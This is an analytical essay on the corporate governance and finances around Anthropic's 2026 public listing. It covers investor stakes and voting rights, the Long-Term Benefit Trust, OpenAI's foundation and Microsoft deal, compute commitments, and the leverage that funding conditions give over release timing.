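Google's purchase shows how little reason a large existing shareholder has to want a low price when it buys more shares. According to a preliminary filing described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026), Google would buy about $10 billion of shares at the public offering price, then assumed to be $74. At $83, the same money bought about 15 million fewer shares, worth about $1.2 billion. But the extra $9 a share added about $15 billion to the value of the roughly 1.65 billion shares Google already owned.

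Google had nevertheless agreed to pay whatever the public paid, so it had no price to negotiate. The private sale could have helped the offering indirectly, because the banks knew that $26 billion was coming and could raise less from the public. But public demand seems to have been strong enough without this help. Krudy (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* that Anthropic raised the number of shares on offer from 825 million to 980 million and still sold them above its expected range of $70 to $78.

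Prices in the first days of trading are stronger evidence than the offering price, because the private sale was at a fixed price and the suppliers' purchases don't explain why other buyers paid $97 or $111. Tully calculates that the private buyers paid $4.4 billion less than their shares were worth at the first day's close.

Early trading is also an imperfect test because the public offering covered only about 8% of Anthropic's shares. The market price, like the price in a funding round, therefore comes from sales of a small part of the company. But many employees and investors were free to sell immediately, the finance professor Jay Ritter told Tully, so more shares were available than in most listings. Dina reports that early staff sold $25 billion of stock.

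Shares in other large technology companies have often fallen after listing. Phillips (2026), in *Anthropic Just Finished Its First Day as a Public Company*, looked at six: Facebook, Alibaba, Uber, Snowflake, Rivian and Arm. Six months after listing, all except Arm traded below their first-day closing price, and three lost more than half their value within a year. A 39% fall from their first-day close would return Anthropic's shares to the May price, so losing more than half their value would take them well below it.

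Public investors can also be wrong about an entire industry. Will Hobbs, chief investment officer at the wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, told Krudy that the listing valuation was "too rich for our tastes". The listing is good evidence that outsiders would also pay the price Amazon and Alphabet booked, but it doesn't show whether AI companies are worth what outsiders pay for them.

### Investments that return as sales

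A related criticism, usually called circular financing, concerns the investors' sales. Suppose a cloud company invests $5 billion in a lab, and the lab spends it all on the company's cloud computing, which costs the company $3 billion to provide. The company reports $5 billion of revenue and $2 billion of operating income, but it has $3 billion less cash than before, in exchange for a stake in the lab. If the lab later fails, the company will have given away $3 billion of computing while reporting a profit on it.

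Removing gains on shares from the investor's profit doesn't correct for this, because the sales are part of operating income.

Several of the labs' agreements combine an investment with a purchase from an investor. The November 2025 deal, for example, paired Microsoft's and Nvidia's investments in Anthropic with a large order for Microsoft's cloud. According to Zinner, AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic stock as Anthropic receives and installs AMD's chips.

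Broadcom's arrangement is the most direct. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes $42 billion of notes used to pay Anthropic's rent for chips. The interest is added to the debt rather than due in cash, so $10 billion borrowed at 9% would grow to about $15.4 billion after five years. Broadcom supplies equipment, offers money to help pay for it and has owned about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock since November.

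Whether the money is circular depends on how much a lab earns from its own customers. Dina reports that Anthropic made $1.72 of revenue for every dollar it spent on computing power in the third quarter of 2026, up from 68 cents a year earlier. In 2025 Anthropic couldn't have paid for its compute without investors' money, so the critics were largely right. By late 2026 its revenue from customers more than covered that cost.

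Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion. If most of the invested money was unspent, it can't have gone back to the suppliers. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because most of the money arrived in 2026 and Anthropic had little time to spend it. Cash from customers and investors also goes into the same accounts, so nobody can tell whose money paid Amazon.

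Sales through the investors' clouds are circular only when the cloud companies buy Claude for themselves. EconoTimes reports that cloud marketplaces brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, but most of that money came from the cloud companies' customers.

Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI is also too large to be just its own investment coming back. The $24.1 billion it received in fiscal 2026 was about twice all the cash it had ever invested in the lab, so most of the money must have come from elsewhere. If it came from ChatGPT's users, OpenAI is a good customer, but if it came from SoftBank and other investors, Microsoft's sales depend on OpenAI's ability to keep raising money.

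Future spending is the larger worry. Zinner puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due in the year after September 2026. That amount is close to Anthropic's annualized third-quarter sales, and the company has ample cash to cover any shortfall. It can meet the remaining commitments only if sales keep growing quickly or investors, perhaps including its suppliers, keep putting in money.

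### The comparison with the telecom boom

In the late 1990s, makers of telephone and internet equipment lent new telecom companies money to buy more equipment, a practice called vendor financing. Lucent, a large American manufacturer, had committed about $8 billion to its customers by late 2000. It had agreed to lend up to $2 billion to one of them, Winstar, which went bankrupt in April 2001. When such customers failed, the manufacturers lost the loans and future sales.

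Broadcom's notes closely resemble this. The shares Amazon and Google hold are different, because a lab owes no interest on its shares and can't default on them. That makes a sudden bankruptcy less likely, but it doesn't make the investment safer, since shareholders are repaid only after lenders.

Many telecom companies built networks years before they had enough traffic to pay for them, but Anthropic's customers already pay it more than it spends on compute. The Next Web reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts in April that demand for Amazon's cloud was growing faster than supply and that its Trainium2 chip had largely sold out. If Anthropic alone got into trouble, Amazon could probably rent much of Anthropic's capacity to other customers.

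OpenAI resembles the telecom companies more closely, because it raised most of its latest completed round from suppliers and met weaker demand than it expected when it sought more money this autumn. Many of the telecom companies failed once outside investors stopped funding them.

The danger for the cloud companies is a fall in demand for AI as a whole. Amazon would then sell less to both labs and have to write down its shares in them, just when other customers for its new data centers would be hardest to find.

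## What votes and board rights the investors have

Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter of Anthropic but can't vote for any of its directors. Microsoft owns about a quarter of OpenAI, where a nonprofit foundation chooses the board. The labs' charters and contracts give these investors a large claim on profits but almost no formal say in who runs the companies, which makes these documents the best evidence that the stakes are passive investments.

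Even shareholders with votes don't vote on whether to release a model. Both labs are Delaware companies, and under Delaware law the directors run a company and choose its chief executive. Shareholders elect the directors and approve a few large changes, such as mergers and amendments to the charter. A shareholder who wants a lab to test its models for longer has to persuade the directors or get them replaced.

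### Who elects Anthropic's directors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of stock, only two of which carry a claim on profits.

| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, co-founders | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Only on certain limited matters |
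| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires one |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | No | Elects a majority of the directors |

The general vote elects three of the seven directors, according to Zinner, and the Class F share can decide all three seats alone. Even if every Class A share voted against the founders' candidate, the candidate would win by 50.1% to 49.9%. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the co-founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each. Their real majority is therefore larger.

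Given the founders' position, Class N's lack of votes matters less than it seems. If every Class N share gained a vote, Amazon's 14.6% of the stock would give it only about 7% of the general vote, because all the ordinary shares together would still have only 49.9% of it.

If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders' votes. The share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven founders in it for 90 days. Class A shareholders would then fill the three seats, and Amazon and Google would still have no vote.

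The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four directors. Anthropic says it designed the Trust to help directors balance profit and public benefit when a decision could have consequences far beyond the company. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors by majority vote, after giving notice to a committee of the board. They serve one-year terms, renewable without limit. In October the Trust had one empty seat and four trustees: the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist.

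The Trust needs an additional approval to fill one of its four board seats. Without it, the Trust could fill only three, the same number as the founders. The terms of Class N don't give Amazon or Google a vote on that approval.

According to Anthropic's registration statement, the Trust has no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Its power comes mainly from choosing the directors who supervise the managers. Mowshowitz adds that the Trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Keeping investors off the board therefore doesn't guarantee that safety specialists control it.

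### The position before the listing

Amazon and Google had no board seats before the listing. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the board under the charter in force in October. Common shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and the Trust had four seats. Holders of voting preferred stock had elected Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the venture capital firm Spark Capital. Amazon and Google held non-voting preferred stock, so they had no part in electing her.

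That preferred seat was the only one reserved for investors. If the director in it didn't approve certain new share issues, other investors gained protection against dilution. An earlier charter also required approval from either that director or 61% of the board for matters listed in a confidential agreement. The general vote now fills all three seats outside the Trust's control, so investors as a group have less formal power than they had when Anthropic was private.

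One of the Trust's board seats was empty in October because Jay Kreps had resigned in May. The board had three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. The Trust could have restored its majority by filling the seat, but for several months the founders' side had the deciding vote.

In March 2025, The New York Times reported on court documents it had obtained from the US government's antitrust case over Google's search business. They showed that Google owned 14% of Anthropic, could own no more than 15%, and had no voting rights, no board seat and no right to send an observer to board meetings. Observers can't vote, but they see the directors' papers and hear their discussions, so without one Google lacked an important source of information and informal influence.

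These documents are unusually good evidence because neither company wrote them to reassure the public. Google's stake after the listing is about 13.3%, which is still below the old 15% limit but doesn't show whether that limit still applies.

### What Amazon's 12% cap covers

The 12% cap that Rijo found in the exhibits to Anthropic's filing presumably uses a broader share count than the 14.6% the prospectus gives for Amazon. The table divides the roughly 1.94 billion shares Amazon held after the listing by three possible share totals.

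| Shares counted | Approximate total | Amazon's percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Shares that exist | 13.2 billion | 14.6% |
| The same, plus shares promised to employees and others | 16.6 billion | Just under 12% |
| The same, plus the shares due under Amazon's remaining notes | 18.2 billion | Just under 11% |

Only the middle count comes close to 12%. The cap therefore probably limits Amazon's percentage of a "fully diluted" total, which includes shares Anthropic has promised but not yet issued but excludes Amazon's unconverted notes.

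The cap stops notes from converting but doesn't force Amazon to sell shares. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) reports that Amazon is holding the remaining notes for now. It gives conversion prices of about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year of the note, so Amazon has no need to hurry to convert them while the shares trade above $80.

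Amazon could have waived the cap on its stake, so the cap is poor evidence that Anthropic was restraining a powerful shareholder. A limit that the investor can lift mainly protects the investor, perhaps by keeping its stake small enough to avoid extra regulatory or accounting duties. Waiving the cap would give Amazon no more votes, because the notes convert into non-voting Class N shares.

### When Class N shareholders can vote

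Delaware law gives every class of stock, including non-voting stock, a separate vote on a charter amendment that would damage that class's rights. If Anthropic proposed an amendment to pay Class N shareholders half the dividend of Class A shareholders, the amendment would need approval from a majority of the Class N shares as well as the usual vote.

Amazon and Google together would probably decide such a vote. Amazon has about 1.9 billion Class N shares and Google almost 1.8 billion. The other known holdings are much smaller, including 846.8 million shares that Anthropic put into its Public Benefit Fund and roughly 190 million that the other buyers in the private sale bought alongside Google. Even with a high estimate of Microsoft's and Nvidia's earlier purchases, Amazon and Google should together have more than two thirds of the class.

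This veto protects the terms of their investment but doesn't cover the company's policies. In January 2024, the Delaware Supreme Court ruled that Fox and Snap shareholders could not demand a class vote on charter amendments protecting the companies' officers from some lawsuits. The amendments limited every shareholder's ability to sue, but the court held that this ability wasn't a right belonging to a particular class. By the same reasoning, Class N shareholders probably could not veto a charter amendment on AI safety.

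Amazon can't gain ordinary votes by converting its own shares, because Class N shares generally become Class A shares only when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them. Moving the shares to an Amazon subsidiary wouldn't convert them.

### What information the investors can demand

Large investors in private companies usually have an investors' rights agreement that entitles them to regular accounts. Anthropic had one, which Rijo lists among the exhibits. The information rights in these agreements normally end when the company goes public, because it must then publish its accounts. US securities rules also generally bar a listed company from giving important information to selected shareholders unless they agree to keep it confidential.

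Delaware law also lets any shareholder, even one without votes, inspect certain company records for a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected misconduct. Amazon could use this right to ask for board minutes about a particular decision. But it would have to explain why it wanted them and might have to go to court, so the right is of little use for following Anthropic's plans from week to week.

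The October charter gave the Trust better access than this. It required Anthropic to notify the Trust before taking certain actions, including transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. That notice would give the Trust's directors time to object.

### Who can override the Trust

The Trust's designers allowed a large enough majority of stockholders to change its powers without the trustees' consent, as Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains. This safeguard worried some outside observers, who pointed out that the Trust would have little independence if investors could easily abolish it.

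*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post from 2024, examines an older charter that offered two ways to change the Trust's terms. One required approval from the founders' voting shares, at least half of the Series A preferred stock (from an early funding round), and at least 75% of the votes of the other preferred stock. The other required 85% of all votes, not counting the Trust's own. Both explicitly excluded non-voting preferred stock, so Amazon and Google could not support a change or block one by withholding consent.

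By October 2026 the charter contained no way for shareholders to override the Trust. In it, loops found a clause for turning the Trust's special stock into ordinary shares, but that required the Trust's consent. loops concluded that any override must be in the separate trust agreement, which was still private. Fortune (2026) had reported in June that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the Trust. If the trust agreement counted votes as the older charter did, the two largest investors would not count toward that supermajority.

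Anthropic published the trust agreement with its registration statement on October 26. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can now overrule the Trust. That would explain why employees have Class E stock, which carries votes only on specified protections. According to Rijo, employees lose this stock if they join a competitor. Anthropic's founders and staff are therefore best placed to override the Trust. Their interests may sometimes match Amazon's, since many of them also own valuable shares, but Amazon can't outvote them.

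### Public benefit and shareholders' lawsuits

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both public benefit corporations. Delaware law requires their directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the company's charter. Anthropic's charter names the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.

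Suppose a lab could earn $2 billion by releasing a model now, but its safety staff want six more months of tests. Directors of an ordinary company could approve the delay, but they would normally justify it as good for shareholders in the long run, for example because an accident would destroy the company's reputation. Directors of a public benefit corporation can also justify it by pointing to the harm an unsafe model might do to other people. But the law doesn't specify how much weight they must give each interest, so they could instead release the model immediately and argue that its medical uses were worth the risk.

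Only shareholders can sue to enforce this balance. People harmed by a model may have other legal claims, but they can't sue the directors for weighing the public benefit badly. To sue in a listed company, shareholders need to own 2% of the stock or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's listing price, $2 million is about 24,100 shares. Non-voting shares count, so Amazon and Google qualify easily, but so do many other investors.

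Such a lawsuit would be hard to win. The directors meet their duty if they inform themselves, have no personal conflict of interest and make a decision that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve. Amazon would be unlikely to overturn a six-month delay if the directors had studied the safety evidence first. A shareholder trying to stop a release as too dangerous would face the same difficulty.

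A future board could propose a charter amendment to end Anthropic's public benefit status. Since 2020, Delaware law has required only an ordinary majority of the votes to pass such an amendment, unless the charter sets a higher threshold. But the directors have to propose it first, and the Trust elects most of them. Amazon and Google could not propose the amendment or supply the votes to pass it.

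### OpenAI's foundation

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the for-profit company and the power to appoint and replace its directors. Microsoft received roughly 27% but no power to appoint directors. It had briefly held a non-voting observer seat on OpenAI's board, which it gave up in July 2024.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, negotiated conditions before allowing the restructuring. On safety and security matters, the for-profit company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order the company to halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

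On paper, OpenAI's rules protect safety decisions from investors more strongly than Anthropic's do. When deciding whether a model is safe, OpenAI's directors must disregard shareholders' returns, whereas Anthropic's must still weigh them. But the OpenAI Foundation's board and the company's board had almost the same members when the arrangement began, so one board offered little independent check on the other.

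One skeptic told Fortune that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement if the structure made it hard to list at a good price. Investors would then have gained influence without voting, by being unwilling to pay the price OpenAI wanted. OpenAI has since postponed its listing to 2027, but weak demand for its shares has several possible causes.

### Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology

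Microsoft gets much more from its contracts with OpenAI than from its shares. Several terms the companies agreed in October 2025 depended on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The companies announced revised terms in April 2026.

| Subject | Terms from October 2025 | Terms from April 2026 |
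|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Until experts confirm AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | No change announced |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until experts confirm AGI | Through 2030 regardless of technical progress, up to a total cap |
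| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI from its revenue | Continued | Ended |
| Sale of OpenAI's models to software developers | Only through Microsoft's cloud until AGI, with limited exceptions | Through any cloud, though new products normally reach Microsoft's first |

Before October 2025, OpenAI's board, which Microsoft couldn't elect, could declare by itself that the company had reached AGI, which would have cut off Microsoft's rights to later technology. The 2025 agreement required an independent panel of experts to verify any such declaration. It also gave Microsoft the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners.

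The AGI terms gave each company a financial interest in what should have been a technical judgment. OpenAI would have stopped sharing revenue once the panel confirmed AGI, so it had a reason to declare AGI early, while Microsoft had a reason to argue that it hadn't been reached. The April revision removed that conflict over payments by giving them a fixed end date.

The license matters for safety because it lets Microsoft release products built on OpenAI's models, subject to the agreed safeguards, without asking OpenAI's directors to approve each product. But it doesn't let Microsoft order OpenAI to finish a model sooner or release it with less testing.

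### Amazon's conditional $35 billion

Amazon must pay $35 billion of its investment in OpenAI only if OpenAI goes public or reaches a technological milestone, which press reports during the negotiations identified as AGI. These conditions don't give Amazon a board seat or a vote on whether OpenAI has met its safety standards.

The conditions on the $35 billion could still affect OpenAI's choices. The money is 29% of what OpenAI agreed to raise in that round, so its managers have a strong reason to complete a listing. If the reported milestone is correct, they also have a reason to say they have reached AGI, and the April revision of the Microsoft agreement did not remove that incentive. A listing is the more practical route because anyone can verify it, whereas experts could argue for years about whether OpenAI has reached AGI.

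These terms give Amazon limited bargaining power as long as the conditions are fixed. Once OpenAI lists, Amazon owes the money whether or not it likes OpenAI's safety policy. Amazon would have more influence if OpenAI needed the cash early and had to ask Amazon to waive the conditions.

### Whether formal rights understate influence

Critics of the passive-investment argument reply that powerful investors rarely need to vote. OpenAI's history supports them. Its investors had no power to appoint its directors, but *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) names investor pressure as one reason Sam Altman returned four days after the board dismissed him in November 2023.

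The documents only partly address this objection. They show that Amazon and Google cannot elect an Anthropic director, choose a trustee or block a merger in an ordinary shareholder vote, and that Microsoft cannot appoint OpenAI's board. Neither lab's published terms give an investor the right to approve or delay the lab's own model releases.

A secret veto is also unlikely at Anthropic, although the company blacked out large parts of its commercial agreements. US securities rules let a company hide contract terms only if they are confidential and not material, meaning not important to a reasonable investor. The missing details Rijo lists include prices, revenue targets and amounts of computing capacity. An investor's right to stop the release of Claude would be material, so hiding it would expose Anthropic to serious legal trouble. The evidence about OpenAI is weaker because OpenAI is still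 private and has not had to publish its contracts in the same way.

No charter can prevent private conversations between executives, and the documents also leave the investors' commercial contracts in place. Zinner notes that these contracts give suppliers rights that their shares don't, such as control over when some financing becomes available, but that this doesn't show that anyone has used those rights to pressure Anthropic.

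Amazon could also threaten to sell its shares once any restrictions on selling end. Heavy selling would probably lower Anthropic's share price, which would hurt employees and make it more expensive for the company to raise money. But a 10% fall would reduce the value of Amazon's own stake by about $16 billion, slightly more than the roughly $14 billion the seven co-founders would lose on their Class A shares. The founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their equity, so the fall would probably hurt Amazon more than it would hurt them.

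## What leverage comes from computing power, funding and sales channels

Anthropic depends on some of its largest shareholders for chips, money and customers. By November 2026 it had made $900.9 billion of purchase and lease commitments, mostly for compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). That is about 13 times its annualized sales for the latest quarter. Even without a vote, Amazon could press Anthropic to release a model sooner by threatening to deliver chips late, hold back money or steer customers toward its own models.

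The labs' dependence on investors for computing power, funding and sales channels is the strongest argument that the investors have influence. Whether a threat by Amazon to withhold these would work depends on what the contracts allow and on how much Amazon would lose by carrying it out.

### Bills that don't depend on use

Anthropic's bills under these commitments rise from $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027 to about $117 billion a year (calculated from EconoTimes' figures) from then until the end of 2030. Nearly all of the rest falls between 2031 and 2045.

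*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) calculates that Amazon, Google and Microsoft account for about 31% of the total. The table combines the three companies' cloud contracts with the SpaceX agreements described in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Average per year | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
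| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the problem |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion | Only if Amazon does the same |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion | As above, but it can also cancel capacity Microsoft hasn't delivered |
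| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | About $37 billion at full capacity | 90 days' notice from either company, after initial periods ending in January and March 2027 |

Google's minimum excludes a further order of TPUs, the AI chips Google designs, for 2028 to 2031. Anthropic expects that order to cost $125 billion to $150 billion. Before the filing, a press report put Anthropic's commitment to Google at $200 billion over five years. Zinner could not establish whether that figure covered the same agreements.

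Anthropic owes the minimum whether or not it uses the chips. If it has used only $90 billion of Amazon's computing by April 2036, it will generally still have to pay the remaining $20 billion. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's own customers can leave at any time.

These terms make a pause in training more expensive. Suppose a lab spends $6 billion a month on compute, half of it on training, and stops training for three months. It saves $9 billion if it pays only for what it uses, but nothing if it has promised minimum payments. Anthropic's published safety policy leaves it "free to take measures such as pausing the development of our AI systems", as AllMind notes, but most of its bills from suppliers, which average $5.9 billion a month over the coming year, would continue through a pause.

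During a training pause, however, Anthropic could use many of the chips to serve customers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that a shortage of capacity could send customers to competitors. While demand exceeds supply, a pause therefore costs Anthropic less than the full amount of the bills. If it holds back a finished model, though, it loses the sales that model would have brought in.

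Fixed bills put pressure on Anthropic to keep selling, but they don't give Amazon leverage, because Amazon can't raise the bill if Anthropic delays a model or lower it if Anthropic releases one sooner. Amazon would gain leverage if Anthropic's sales fell short and the lab had to ask for easier terms, because Amazon could then ask for something in return. Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, so that it can still pay if demand is lower than expected.

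Suppliers have some choice over deliveries. Microsoft told investors in October that some of the capacity it rents was running late, according to Sean. But Amazon would risk $110 billion of orders by delivering late on purpose, because that could be a breach that frees Anthropic from the contract. It could more safely withhold favors it never promised, such as early access to a new chip or extra capacity during a shortage.

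SpaceX has the most direct leverage over Anthropic. From early 2027 it can give 90 days' notice and withdraw computing capacity worth about $3.1 billion a month, and its own model, Grok, competes with Claude. But SpaceX would need a very good reason to cancel, because at that rate Anthropic would pay it about $37 billion a year, roughly twice SpaceX's entire 2025 revenue of $18.7 billion, according to AllMind.

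### Moving Claude to other chips

A supplier has less leverage over a lab that can easily move its models elsewhere. A trained model is a very large set of numbers, and any modern AI chip can store and multiply them. The software that divides the model among many chips, moves numbers between them and schedules each calculation is harder to move, because engineers have to write much of it separately for Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium.

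Labs that switch chips also have to check that the model's answers are as good as before. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, and the errors can build up. In 2025 Anthropic traced some of Claude's poor answers to a hidden bug in Google's TPU compiler, which translates engineers' code into instructions for the chip. US competition officials have included such switching costs among their concerns about cloud partnerships.

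Anthropic has already done much of this work. It trains and runs Claude on all three kinds of chip and assigns each job to the chips that suit it best. Customers' requests are the easiest to move between kinds of chip because each one needs only a few chips for a short time. A large training run is harder to move because it uses thousands of chips together, and engineers have usually tuned it for one kind.

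The larger obstacle to switching suppliers is finding available chips. No other supplier is likely to have five gigawatts of spare computing capacity, so Anthropic could not quickly replace its agreement with Amazon, or the one with Google and Broadcom, even if its software ran perfectly on every chip.

Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centers. This would make Anthropic less dependent on cloud companies, but it would still need chips from Nvidia, Broadcom or another designer.

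### What each funding condition rewards

Several suppliers have promised Anthropic money on conditions. The table shows what remained after the listing.

| Source | Still available | What releases the money | Effect of a delayed release | Effect of a training pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $15 billion | Delivery of compute, in steps of $5 billion | None directly | None, unless Anthropic slows the deliveries |
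| Google | $10 billion | Revenue over the previous twelve months, and conditions in certain compute contracts | Could postpone the money | Could postpone it later, if sales suffer |
| AMD | $2.5 billion | Delivery and installation of AMD's chips | None directly | Could postpone it if Anthropic installs chips more slowly |
| Broadcom | Up to $42 billion | Rent due on Broadcom's equipment | None directly | None directly |

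Amazon's facility was originally $20 billion, and its $5 billion purchase in the May round reduced that to $15 billion. According to the passages of Amazon's filings that AllMind quotes, the money becomes available "as we reach certain delivery milestones of compute capacity", where "we" means Amazon. Zinner describes them as milestones that Anthropic meets. Under Amazon's wording, a late delivery would leave Anthropic waiting for both the chips and the money.

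The condition depends on building data centers and filling them with Amazon's hardware, not on when Anthropic releases a model. A pause could matter if Anthropic asked Amazon to slow its deliveries, especially because the facility expires in May 2029, 30 months after the listing.

Google's condition is the most closely connected to releases. Rijo reports that Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets, whereas Zinner puts the amount available before the listing at $20 billion. The May round probably explains the difference. Cloud companies other than Amazon supplied $10 billion of that round, and if Google provided it under the same agreement, $20 billion would have remained. Google's $10 billion purchase at the listing then reduced the remainder to $10 billion.

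Under such a target, delaying a model's release can delay the investor's money by the same amount of time. Suppose a lab sells $5 billion a month, a new model would raise that to $6 billion, and an investor will provide $10 billion once the lab's revenue over the previous twelve months reaches $70 billion. If the lab releases the model at the start of January, it reaches the target at the end of October. If it waits until the start of April to run more safety tests, it reaches the target three months later, at the end of the following January.

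Receiving $10 billion three months late costs the lab about $125 million at a 5% interest rate, while the same delay costs it $3 billion in sales. Google's condition therefore adds little to the commercial pressure any lab faces to release a better model. The condition would matter more if the lab were about to run out of cash or if the delay ran past the agreement's end date of December 2030.

Anthropic had drawn none of the facility by June 30. It says it has exceeded Google's targets in the past. Google can defer the funding tied to these targets, so missing one would not necessarily end the agreement. But the targets are still secret, so outsiders can't tell how much room Anthropic has for a delay.

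Zinner also reports a cap of 14.99% on Google's ownership, which Google can waive, so the limit in the older court documents has barely changed. The remaining $10 billion would buy about 120 million shares at the listing price and raise Google's stake to roughly 14.1%, still below the cap.

Broadcom's notes pay Anthropic's rent directly, so Anthropic receives no cash from them. The notes usually carry 9% interest, but those issued during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period" carry 13%. On $10 billion of notes, the higher rate would add about $400 million in interest in the first year.

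This arrangement rewards Anthropic for leasing Broadcom's equipment and keeping to the agreement. As far as the published terms show, postponing a model would not by itself raise the rate. The notes could make a training pause easier to afford, because Anthropic could add rent to its debt instead of paying it from current sales. The risk would come later, if a long delay left Anthropic unable to meet its obligations while Broadcom was leasing it equipment, holding its debt and owning some of its shares.

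Anthropic warns in its filing that Broadcom's loan creates potential conflicts of interest, according to a Reuters report described by Dina (2026) in *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*. As a lender, Broadcom would normally want Anthropic to avoid spending more than it can repay, but as a chip supplier, it would want Anthropic to order more chips.

Investors have less leverage from threatening to withhold money than they did in 2025, when Anthropic could not have paid for its compute without them. Its revenue now more than covers its compute costs. Anthropic also had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and Zinner reports that it expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing.

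Together these come to about $249 billion, before subtracting any spending since September. Amazon's and Google's remaining facilities total $25 billion, about a tenth of that. Anthropic could refuse a demand attached to the $25 billion and still pay more than three years of bills at the coming year's rate. But the bills will rise, and the listing proceeds would cover only about one year of the average bills between late 2027 and 2030. If sales stopped growing, investors could regain much of the leverage they have lost.

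### Selling through a competitor

Cloud marketplaces brought in 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025, according to EconoTimes. In the first nine months of 2026, the share was 44%, or about $14.6 billion.

The share of Anthropic's sales made through the marketplaces seems to be falling. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) puts it at 48% for the first half of the year, which implies about 40% for the third quarter. Marketplace sales still grew quickly, to about $6.8 billion in those three months compared with $7.8 billion in the previous six, but Anthropic's other sales grew faster.

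The cloud marketplaces bill customers and pass the money on to Anthropic after taking a fee. A cloud company can therefore see who buys Claude and how much they spend, which would help it choose whom to approach with its own models. It also decides how prominently to display each model and what discounts to offer on its own models.

Amazon's cloud customers can use Anthropic's full platform without a separate login or bill, according to The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic*. Many large companies have committed to spend a minimum amount with their cloud provider, and purchases through its marketplace often count toward that minimum. Such a company might keep using a weaker model rather than set up a new contract with Anthropic.

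Amazon has reasons not to exploit this leverage. When a customer buys $100 of Claude through Amazon's cloud, Amazon keeps a fee and often supplies the computing. If the customer switches to Amazon's Nova, Amazon keeps the whole $100 but must pay to run the model. If the customer dislikes Nova and moves to Google's or Microsoft's cloud, which both offer Claude, Amazon loses the $100 and perhaps the customer's other business.

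The marketplace gives Amazon more power over how Anthropic sells a model than over when it releases one. Amazon could promote a new version of Claude heavily or hardly at all, but it could not sell a model that Anthropic was holding back for more tests. However, a cloud company could reward faster releases with better promotion, and would naturally do so in private commercial discussions.

Amazon's control of payments also seems to give it leverage. Zinner explains that when Amazon's old convertible notes come due, Amazon can collect the principal by "set-off", deducting it from money it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements. For example, if Amazon owed Anthropic $2 billion and Anthropic owed Amazon $1 billion on a note, Amazon could pay just $1 billion.

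Amazon would be worse off using this right near today's share price, because the notes convert into shares worth far more than the principal.

### What the investors would lose

The main reply to the argument from contracts is that the investors also depend on the labs. Microsoft is the clearest example. Its revenue from OpenAI rose from an average of $6 billion a quarter in fiscal 2026 to $10 billion in the quarter to September 2026. Bishop reports that the $10 billion was about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue, and more than the company made from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows licenses and Surface devices.

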